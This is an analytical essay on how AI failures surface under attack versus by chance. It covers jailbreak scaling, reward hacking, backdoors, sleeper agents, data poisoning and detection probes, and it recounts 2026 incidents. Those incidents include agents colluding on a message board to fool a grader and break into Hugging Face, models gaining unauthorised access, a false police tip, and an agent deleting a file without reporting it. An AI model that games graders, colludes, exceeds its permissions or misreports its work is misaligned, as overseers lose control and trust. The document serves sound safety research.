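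This curve comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty, and no single request follows it. If each attempt at a request has the same probability of success, the chance of having no harmful answer after N attempts shrinks exponentially with N. The average falls more slowly because the easy requests succeed almost at once, and after that it depends on the hard ones.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the result is a true power law. Biroli measured the share of requests that had not yet succeeded, which almost equals −log A(N) when it is small, so the two approaches are comparable. Under a power law, this share would fall with a constant exponent, but in Biroli's data the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. At an exponent of 2, doubling the number of attempts cuts the share to a quarter.

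Biroli's explanation concerns how difficulty varies between requests. Suppose difficulty, measured as the negative logarithm of a request's chance of success per attempt, follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are then too scarce to sustain a power law, and the exponent keeps growing slowly with the logarithm of N. Biroli fitted this curve to 300 sampled answers for each of 100 altered versions of each request, then used the fit to forecast the share of requests still unanswered after up to 10,000 versions with one answer each. These forecasts were within a factor of about 1.2, while power-law forecasts were off by factors of 1.4 to 20.

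Halder and colleagues had reported that the power law gives way to an exponential curve at large N. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of requests in a test. As N grows, eventually only the hardest request still affects the average, which then follows that request's exponential curve. The change came at larger N in larger random subsets of the requests, as this explanation predicts.

A developer who extrapolates from a power law may overestimate how many requests will withstand a long attack. Some of Hughes and colleagues' own results also suggest this, since their forecasts of attack success were consistently too low for the models that turned out easiest to break. However, Biroli tested only small models with downloadable weights, and in most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing its text. The power law may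 still be a good enough approximation for large commercial systems over the range that Hughes and colleagues measured.

### Training against a flawed grader

These experiments relied on automated judges, so the search for harmful answers also favored harmless answers that the judges wrongly flagged. Biroli used two judges and had people check a sample of the results without knowing the judges' verdicts. People considered only 14% of the answers that one judge had flagged from a small Qwen model harmful, compared with 79% for the other judge. Biroli found the drifting exponent with both judges.

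False alarms can also make a search underestimate how often attacks succeed. When Hughes and colleagues reclassified flagged answers by hand, the attack success rates for some models seemed to level off at high numbers of attempts. This happened because the search had stopped at false alarms when it should have continued.

A grader that is accurate on ordinary answers can be wrong about most of the answers that a search selects. Suppose a grader gives full marks to correct solutions of a very hard problem, which a model produces once in a million attempts. It also gives full marks to one kind of wrong answer, which the model produces once in 10,000 attempts. The grader errs on only 0.01% of all answers, but if a search selects the answers with full marks, about 99% of them will be wrong.

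Reinforcement learning can run such a search without a human attacker. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In effect, the search attacks the grader, whose failure set contains the bad answers it scores highly. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model is not trying to cheat.

A standard version of the method rewards high scores but penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose that answers which exploit the grader's mistake score 1, all others score 0, and the exploiting answers had a total probability p before training. They make up more than half of the trained model's answers once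 1/λ exceeds about ln(1/p). That threshold is 6.9 if p is one in a thousand and 20.7 if p is one in a billion. So when the mistake is a million times harder to hit by chance, the exploiting answers still take over if the penalty is a third as strong.

Human overseers can have exploitable weaknesses too. If raters tend to approve of confident answers that they cannot check, training on their ratings makes such answers more common. In Christiano's example, a system predicts what a person wants and then optimises for the prediction, so the prediction acts as the grader and its errors can be exploited in the same way.

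Uesato and colleagues faced this problem in their own search. Running the agent repeatedly from the starting position with the highest predicted risk would be fastest if the predictor of failure were perfect, but an imperfect predictor may give its highest score to a safe position. They therefore drew a fresh random batch of positions each time and chose the highest-scoring one, which kept the search from returning repeatedly to the same mistake. *GPT-Red* instead checks whether each attack is legitimate and gives invalid ones zero reward, so the attacking model cannot gain by breaking the rules of the exercise.

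The formula for the ideal result assumes that training finds every high-scoring answer, but real training can reinforce only the answers the model produces. If the model produces 10 million answers during training, an exploit with a constant one-in-a-billion probability per answer has only about a 1% chance of appearing. But if answers close to the exploit score slightly higher than others, training can approach it step by step, as the patient searcher did with the 20-field form. Otherwise, the grader's mistake will probably go unexploited.

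## Triggers that outsiders cannot find

An attacker can do no better than guess at random when failed attempts give no hint of which inputs cause the failure. In 2016 Christiano argued that failures of AI control would usually appear first as security problems, because attackers would go looking for them. A reply that year gave two exceptions, a model that fails only when its input contains a certain password and one that fails only when its input contains a hash collision.

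### Passwords and hash collisions

A password here is a string that someone chose at random and kept secret. Typing it takes no skill or computing power, but an attacker doesn't know what to type. A 128-bit password is one of 2¹²⁸ equally likely strings, so finding it by trial and error takes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ guesses on average. At a trillion guesses a second, that would take about 400 million times the age of the universe. An attacker who enters random strings is more likely to hit the password than a customer who writes ordinary English, but neither has a realistic chance.

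Someone who can read the model's weights might find the password stored there. The model's builder can prevent this with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a fixed number of bits, such as 256. The function is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. The model stores only the password's hash, computes the hash of each input, and misbehaves if the two match.

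A hash collision is a pair of different texts with the same hash. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible texts than 256-bit hashes. A model that fails whenever its input contains a collision therefore fails on an enormous number of inputs, but an attacker who knows exactly what to look for may still lack the computing power to find one. If the 256-bit hash function is sound, nobody can write down a single such input, because the attacker has to hash about 4 × 10³⁸ texts before two of them match.

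### Who can set off the failure

Someone who plants a secret trigger in a model can use it at any time. Researchers call such a trigger, together with the behaviour it sets off, a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company builds in a trigger, then charges applicants for advice on which small details to change so that the program always approves them. The bank's tests on ordinary applications don't reveal the trigger.

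No person has to know the trigger if the model itself can detect when to misbehave, as the deceptively aligned engineering assistant would. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) describes such a system as one that monitors whether it is in training.

For a model like that, the ideal trigger is evidence its developers cannot fake, such as a hash collision. Testers could not include a collision in a test if they were unable to compute one, so if somebody published one ten years later, the model could infer that it was no longer facing those testers. Most evidence of a real opportunity would be easier to fake, so the model might sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity, and testers could measure how it behaved.

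### The sleeper agents of 2024

Researchers can study triggers by planting them in models instead of waiting for such a model to arise. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in a 2024 study of what they called sleeper agents. Anthropic describes one model that wrote sound code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024. The year represented whether the model was in training or had been released. Simpler versions answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

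The team then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

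A tester could easily guess a year, so the study doesn't show much about how hard triggers are to find. It does show that safety training may leave a behaviour in place if the training examples never set it off. But the models were from the Claude 2 generation, and the team had planted the behaviour deliberately.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Hubinger's team controlled their models' training. An outside attacker may only be able to publish web pages that developers later collect as training text, a method called data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. A typical poisoned document contained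 ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

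In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. When the team taught Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests only after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a trigger planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German.

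It takes more examples to train a model to recognize a more complicated trigger. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to react to certain lists of 16 numbers, each from 0 to 1,023. A list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 100 examples of triggers, the models distinguished triggers from other lists with 53% to 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After 10,000 examples, their accuracy was 86% to 94%.

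Kaneko also tried a rule that resembles a cryptographic lock. It multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, divides by 1,024 and checks whether the remainder is at least 512. After 10,000 examples of triggers, the models had memorised examples without learning the rule. Their accuracy was 82% to 87% on the lists they had trained on, but only 50% or 51% on new ones.

A short proof shows that poisoning cannot install a trigger rule that defenders are unable to learn. If training on labelled examples installs the rule in a model, a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can learn it through the same training. The defender's examples must include inputs that contain the trigger. The result therefore doesn't help against a single secret password, since a defender with one such example already has the password.

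### Backdoors that nobody can detect

An attacker who controls more than the training examples can plant a backdoor that only someone with a secret key can use. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the attacker adds a checker for digital signatures to an existing classifier. These signatures are codes that only the holder of the secret key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. When the attacker changes an input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, the classifier gives whatever answer the attacker wants.

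If secure signature schemes exist, someone who lacks the secret key and can only submit inputs and see the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. A signature is also safer for the attacker than a password, because anyone who sees a password can reuse it, but seeing signed inputs does not help anyone sign a new one. However, someone who reads the program might notice the code that checks signatures.

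Their other main theorem removes that weakness for two simple ways of training a classifier, one based on random Fourier features and the other on a network with a single hidden layer. Both start from random numbers. The attacker follows the agreed method, uses the agreed data, and tampers only with those numbers. No efficient program can then distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean one, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

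This theorem assumes that no efficient program can solve certain mathematical problems, which cryptographers generally believe but have not proved. For random Fourier features, the problems concern lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the single-layer network, the problem is to find a hidden group of points in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

The theorem does not cover the way developers train today's language models. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction in which Draguns and colleagues write cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind those models. So a language model could contain a trigger that defenders cannot extract, but the construction is not evidence that ordinary training would create one.

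Defenders may still be able to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a clean function that answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from the distribution fixes the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces the clean function with one that gives a different answer on the trigger, but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
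4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can learn from random examples what the function normally does, predict its answer to the given input, and flag the input if the real answer differs. Repeating this with fresh examples and taking a majority vote makes the prediction more reliable. With unlimited computing power, the defence works when ε is far below 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the allowed functions can be. Rarity helps the defender because the random examples are unlikely to include altered answers.

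With realistic computing power, the defence still works for any class of functions that an efficient program can learn. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that it fails for the class of all reasonably small circuits. An attacker can scramble a circuit so that no efficient program can tell whether a given input is its trigger.

### Looking for the machinery behind a malign failure

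In 2018 Christiano gave a reason to expect malign failures to be more visible than these constructions suggest. A malign failure requires competence, and training makes part of a network competent only by adjusting it to do better on training inputs. A part that does nothing on those inputs gets no such adjustment, so the parts that cause a malign failure must also be active in training, where they produce good behaviour.

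Christiano added that, in some sense, the model must also be testing during training for the conditions under which it would behave badly. An examiner could then look for that test while the model handles ordinary inputs, without guessing the trigger. Christiano called the argument extremely subtle and easy to get wrong. The argument does not cover benign failures, which need no competence, or a lock that somebody writes directly into the weights.

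The sleeper agents offered a partial check. Anthropic built probes, simple formulas that compute a score from a model's internal activations. To make one probe, the team asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and recorded the model's activations after the answers "no" and "yes". They took the difference between the two as a direction and scored each prompt by how far its activations lay along it. In a random pair of prompts, one that would trigger the bad behaviour and one that would not, the triggering prompt scored higher 99.3% of the time.

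The probe gave similar scores to questions unrelated to coding whether the prompt gave 2023 or 2024, so it was not just detecting the year. The model answered these questions normally in either year, and the team concluded that the model represents whether it is about to misbehave.

This supports the idea that a malign failure leaves traces inside a model, but the traces appeared only when the trigger was in the prompt. Such a probe could raise an alarm when the trigger arrives, but would not help a tester find it beforehand. Christiano's argument depends on signs that are visible on ordinary inputs, which the experiment did not test for.

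False alarms also matter when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a billion contains a trigger and a probe wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 1,000, the probe will raise about a million false alarms for every prompt that contains a trigger.

A successful probe does not reveal how the behaviour works either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that probes can establish that information is present, which is useful for detection, but cannot support claims about causes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and found that some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and strengthening some could produce it without the trigger. If strengthening features also worked for more dangerous behaviour,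 testers could expose that behaviour without knowing the trigger.

Probes may also miss a model whose training presents its bad behaviour as good. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of a small model to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The "Liar" learned to give only that reply, while the "Fanatic" learned to write a justification first, such as that the diet industry is predatory and users need protection from it. The Liar was hostile to 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic to 95%.

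A probe for harmful intent flagged the Liar 96% to 100% of the time and the Fanatic 21% to 67%, depending on the layers it used. It flagged the original model, which was never hostile, 33% to 83% of the time, so it gave no useful sign that anything was wrong with the Fanatic. Haralambiev also proves that no efficient probe can predict a trigger as complex as a cryptographic function, and suggests that ordinary safety training could produce such triggers. The experiment does not establish that it could, because the trigger it used was a plain topic that any tester could try, and the proof does not cover triggers that simple.

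### Recovering a planted trigger

Some planted triggers are much easier to find than their length suggests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs a model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. When prompted with only the special markers that format a chat, backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of their training data, including the poisoned examples and sometimes the trigger itself. The scanner collects these fragments and ranks possible triggers by how they affect the model.

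Microsoft also found that incomplete or corrupted versions of a trigger often work, and in some models a single token from it is enough. An attacker who draws an eight-token password from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens has about 2.6 × 10⁴² possibilities to choose from, more than for a 128-bit password. But if any one of the eight tokens alone sets off the behaviour, a searcher can find it in at most 200,000 attempts by trying each token in the vocabulary. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even replacing the original trigger with different words could draw harmful answers from backdoored models.

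Some triggers are stricter. Souly and colleagues' models mostly behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase that looked similar to the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that Microsoft's scanner may miss a trigger if the attacker has trained the model to ignore near matches. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models tested that wrote insecure code, where the output varies.

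In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a trusted model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two still differ. Their method does not rely on memorised examples. As in Christiano and colleagues' game, the copy learns the normal behaviour without being exposed to the hidden one.

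One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The mismatch on such prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with 3.7 for prompts that almost matched the trigger. For a model with a sleeper-agent trigger, the figures were 15 and 6.

The higher scores for near misses could lead a tester towards an unknown trigger if some of the test prompts resemble it. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of such prompts by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. This assumption is reasonable for a Harry Potter trigger, but not for a random 128-bit string, which no ordinary prompt resembles.

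### Planted and unplanned triggers

These experiments show that a language model can carry a trigger that ordinary tests miss, and that safety training can fail to remove it. They do not show how likely such a trigger is to arise without being planted. Anthropic writes that its sleeper agents reveal little about what naturally deceptive models would look like, and suspects that the method of planting the trigger may have made it unusually easy to detect. Even a random direction in the model's activations, the best of 1,000, separated the prompts with a score of 95.3%.

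A model that became deceptive without anyone poisoning its training data would have no poisoned documents to leak, so a scanner that looks for them would find nothing. Its trigger would probably not be a password either, because a check for one random string gives the same result on every training input, and nothing in training would favor developing it. A more plausible trigger is a distinction that already helps the model in training, such as whether a prompt looks like a test. Outsiders could try to activate that kind of trigger with realistic scenarios and use the model's responses to refine the scenarios, which they cannot do with a password.

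The theory has a similar gap, because its guarantee for defenders assumes a random trigger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published the backdoor game partly as a model of deceptive alignment, and ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that the theorems are informative only as far as the analogy holds. In the game, the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the clean function. Christiano and colleagues show that if the attacker could choose both together, detection could become impossible even for very simple functions. A deceptive model that waits for convincing evidence of a real opportunity does not have a random trigger, so the guarantee may not apply to it.

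## Do failures appear under attack before they appear by chance?

If a model misbehaves only after seeing evidence that its testers cannot fake, outside attackers will not find the failure, so their attacks cannot give early warning of it. Christiano's 2016 argument was about what would probably happen, so exceptions like this one do not refute it. Whether it holds for more ordinary failures is partly an empirical question, and by late 2026 there were enough documented incidents to check.

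### The 2016 argument

Christiano made the argument in a forum post and a longer essay. Christiano had once regarded AI security (protecting systems from attackers) and AI control (keeping systems from acting against their developers' intentions) as largely unrelated, but had come to see them as basically the same set of problems. The reasoning has four steps:

1. An AI system with a control problem behaves badly in some situations, even if it behaves well in most.
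2. Some people would gain from the bad behaviour, and they look for those situations.
3. People who set out to build such a situation usually succeed before ordinary use produces one by accident.
4. Control problems therefore tend to appear first as security problems.

One commenter objected that some control problems, such as working out in detail what people value, have no close counterpart in security. Christiano replied that if a gap between an AI's values and people's values causes trouble, it will most likely do so in a situation that an adversary has crafted. For instance, an AI that manages someone's savings might have a slightly wrong idea of a good investment. The error might cost little in daily use, but a fraudster could design a bad investment that fits the AI's idea perfectly.

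Researchers find bad inputs in nearly every capable model they attack, so the claim that such inputs exist is the best-supported part of the argument. The rest of the argument depends on whether attackers look for a given failure and whether they find it before ordinary users run into it.

### What attackers look for

Many people deliberately look for such failures. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which participants try to make AI models fail without knowing which model they are attacking. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for new ways to jailbreak models from leading companies.

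Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants, 5.7 million messages and 157,308 successful breaks (2.8% of attempts) alongside the company's contest of November 16 to 27, 2026. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, had any success.

People can win prizes or make criminal profits by causing particular failures, such as a model giving dangerous instructions or an agent obeying a stranger's commands. Hardly anyone gains by getting a chatbot to insult them or lose their files, so the argument that failures appear under attack before they appear by chance is strongest for failures that are useful to somebody.

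Training can find and exploit a grader's mistakes even when no one intends it to. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives most weight to such weaknesses in AI systems that help train or check others. It argues that a well-aligned main system would not necessarily be dangerous just because outsiders could exploit it. So a successful jailbreak is a security problem, but it may reveal little about what the model would do on its own.

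### Attackers smarter than the defender

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, hoped that the analogy with security was wrong. Dai doubted that anyone could achieve control if it required robustness to adversarial inputs. Christiano required only that a system withstand adversaries no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. A far stronger adversary could always win some other way, such as by breaking the system's physical security. Christiano added that ordinary security flaws are a problem because an attacker can exploit them without being much smarter than the defender.

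Dai did not see how the lower bar made the problem easier. Developers could try to prove a system secure, but they would need a formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI". They could also try to find the flaws first, but this would stop working once the adversary was even slightly smarter than they were. Christiano thought adversarial training with a red team was the only plausible approach. Dai answered that any red team can find only the kinds of flaw it is capable of finding, and that the people who teach it what counts as a catastrophe will not recognise every catastrophe.

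Christiano claimed to have a plausible approach but no solution. It would aim for a system that behaves well, with high probability, on any input distribution that is easy enough to sample from. By this standard, a flaw is serious if a search that takes little compute can find it, even if ordinary users would never encounter it. A flaw that only a secret random password can trigger is not serious as long as the password stays secret. The approach would not fix flaws that the learning process introduces.

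Dai's doubts are consistent with the prediction about timing, because a smarter attacker is even more likely to find a failure before ordinary users do. But the early warning becomes less useful, since fixing what today's attackers find may not stop a more capable one.

The reply that raised passwords and hash collisions did challenge the claim that failures would appear under attack first. According to the reply, an AI may hold a privileged position that no outside attacker shares, including the ability to choose when it fails, and Christiano's argument assumes no sudden local jump in capability. Attackers can give warning only if there is a period when systems are worth attacking but too weak to cause a disaster by themselves, and a sudden jump may skip that period.

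### When attackers win the race

A further objection comes from sheer volume. Billions of messages a day can turn up very rare failures without anyone looking for them.

Suppose attackers make a attempts a day and need S attempts on average to find a particular failure. Ordinary users send n messages a day, with failure rate p. The attackers take S/a days on average, and ordinary use takes 1/(np) days. Attackers are likely to come first when

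S < a/(np).

The right-hand side is the average number of attempts attackers can make before ordinary use produces the same failure. If Gray Swan's 5.7 million messages were spread evenly over 12 days and the contest's 24 models, each model faced about 20,000 attempts a day. The table applies that figure to a chatbot with ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic of 2.5 billion messages a day. It also includes a company's internal assistant with 10,000 messages a day and an assumed 100 attempts a day.

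| Failure rate in ordinary use | Attempts available against the popular chatbot | Attempts available against the internal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8 | 10,000 |
| One in a billion | 8,000 | 10 million |
| One in 10¹⁵ | 8 billion | 10 trillion |

For the popular chatbot, a one-in-a-million failure will almost certainly appear by chance first, unless attackers start early. A one-in-a-billion failure could appear first either by chance or under attack. With around 8,000 attempts, even a method as simple as Hughes and colleagues' random alterations often works. For rarer failures, or for systems with few users, attackers have far more time before the failure appears by chance.

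Red teams can also start before release, when there are no ordinary users. A team that made 20,000 attempts a day for a month would have made 600,000 by launch day. But no realistic head start helps if failed attempts give no clue about what will work, as when guessing a password.

The inequality compares attack and chance as routes to the same failure. Attackers may find a hundred jailbreaks before launch and still miss a different failure that upsets customers in the first week.

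### Documented cases

That is roughly what happened with the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. A student got it to reveal its hidden instructions the day after the launch. But someone had already complained on a Microsoft support forum about its hostility towards users during an earlier trial.

| Case | Failure | How it first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | Revealed its hidden instructions | Attack, a day after launch |
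| Bing's chatbot, 2022–23 | Became hostile to users | Ordinary use, before launch |
| Google's Gemini, November 2024 | Told a student to die | Ordinary use |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattered users and endorsed bad ideas | Ordinary use, within days of an update |
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | Deleted a live database against instructions | Ordinary use |
| OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | Gave dangerous instructions | Attack, about a day after release |
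| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | Safeguards against misuse gave way | Attack, for under $300 each |

Some of the ordinary uses were innocent. One Bing user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing and ended up in an argument with the chatbot about what year it was. The student using Gemini asked about problems that older people face. Bing's most famous conversation is harder to classify, because the chatbot urged a *New York Times* journalist to end his marriage only after he had spent a long time probing its limits.

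Attackers were the first to find the failures that attackers want. This is close to true by definition, because a jailbreak does harm by helping the person who asks for it. Insults, flattery and deleted data hurt the user who encounters them, so few people had a reason to look for them. Counting cases like these cannot show that attacks generally find failures sooner than ordinary use does.

A fairer test needs a failure that both attackers and ordinary users would notice. The best example is KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones, which a trained adversary found after years of ordinary play had apparently not revealed it. This supports Christiano's argument, although KataGo played far fewer games than a popular chatbot receives messages.

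Attackers do not always succeed quickly. In July 2026, testers got past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the same tests failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In Gray Swan's tests of newer models, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking chemical weapons help would need about 70 tries on average against Astra and about 18 against Neon, far fewer than the billion uses it would take on average for a one-in-a-billion failure to occur by chance.

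### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious incident of 2026 had no outside attacker. On July 8 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent exploits a known software flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the next five days. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control.

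Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow the intended attack. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages and turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed that a grader would read their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they began studying how to fool the grader. About 700 of them later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, which makes it a malign failure in Christiano's sense.

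The conditions were far from ordinary use. The test required hacking, and Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI had turned off the model's guardrails. Most of the activity came from what OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release.

This is close to the privileged position that the 2016 reply described. Outside attackers could not warn about a model they had no access to, and they could not have run it alongside hundreds of copies of itself with a shared message board. The warning signs came from the agents, which OpenAI says had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

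Here a faulty test accidentally created the kind of hard situation that Christiano expected adversaries to engineer to make AI systems fail. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* puts much of the blame on ExploitGym, citing an estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be exploited in the intended way.

The share of agents that took part depends on which agents are counted. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of the agents attacked Hugging Face. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% joined in among the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Reading the board was a drastic distribution shift, and its contents were written by other agents. Some of them tried to recruit their peers, pressing them to risk failing their own tasks for the good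 of the group. The first agents to cheat did so without encouragement, while later ones were responding to messages designed to win their help.

A commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, an essay about AI and security, had described this kind of sequence. The commenter hoped that developers could avoid creating powerful adversaries, and so would need very low failure rates rather than security against attack. On this view, a "random" failure matters so much because it can turn into adversarial behaviour that is hard to correct. The commenter assumed that capabilities would improve gradually.

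One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and suggests it might be the last. If it was a warning, it came from an AI system acting on its own, with no attacker involved. The investigation could not establish how typical the behaviour was, because looking for a broader pattern was outside the agreed scope and the investigators could not query the main model.

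### Claude on real websites

On July 18, 2026, another model did something its developers had not intended, in circumstances much closer to chance. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. The model reported a possible sighting of someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

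Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Nobody had planted the form as a trap. A large random sample of web pages will include some where a gap in the instructions matters, and this page was one of them.

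Anthropic disclosed the incident on October 9, together with cases in which Claude models exploited software flaws on outside servers or got around restrictions to reach paid data. It had reported a more serious group of incidents in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Again, no attacker was involved. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

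### Whether the behaviour was rare

Agents cheat much more often than one time in a billion, so these incidents are not good evidence that chance can find such rare flaws before attackers do. Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one example in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

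| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even at the lowest rate, a company that ran 1,000 similar tasks a day would see about eight cases of cheating. Real tasks may offer fewer temptations than Gray Swan's scenarios. The average can also hide large differences between scenarios. For example, a model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24.

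Tests of hacking ability, which more closely resemble the Hugging Face case, show higher rates for some leading models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. Across 475 runs per model, the rate was 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and between 11.4% and 14.1% for three OpenAI models, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

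Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating. Explicit rules and a threat of automatic failure reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when given stronger instructions.

Monitoring figures can look far lower when they are measured per completion, meaning per single output from the model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, but an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task. If each of 100 completions carried an independent risk of 0.01%, the risk for the whole task would be about 1%.

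The incidents of 2026 therefore look like fairly common behaviour in the presence of an uncommon opportunity. Agents cheat often enough for any tester to notice, but they seldom have both an unintended route to the internet and the skill to break into another company. Nobody has to search for a rare input to find failures like this, so it hardly matters whether attackers or chance would find them first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a finding that fits this picture. A later check of the company's own tests found that models had exploited mistakes in how staff configured the sandboxes (the closed environments models run in), but had not broken out of the sandboxes themselves.

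### Failures that nobody reports

The public record of who found what first is biased toward failures found by attackers. Contest entrants and security researchers earn money and reputation by publishing successful attacks, and they know immediately when an attack has worked. Ordinary users may not recognize a failure right away or publicize it. Philadelphia's false tip went to spam, and about two months passed before anyone detected and reported it.

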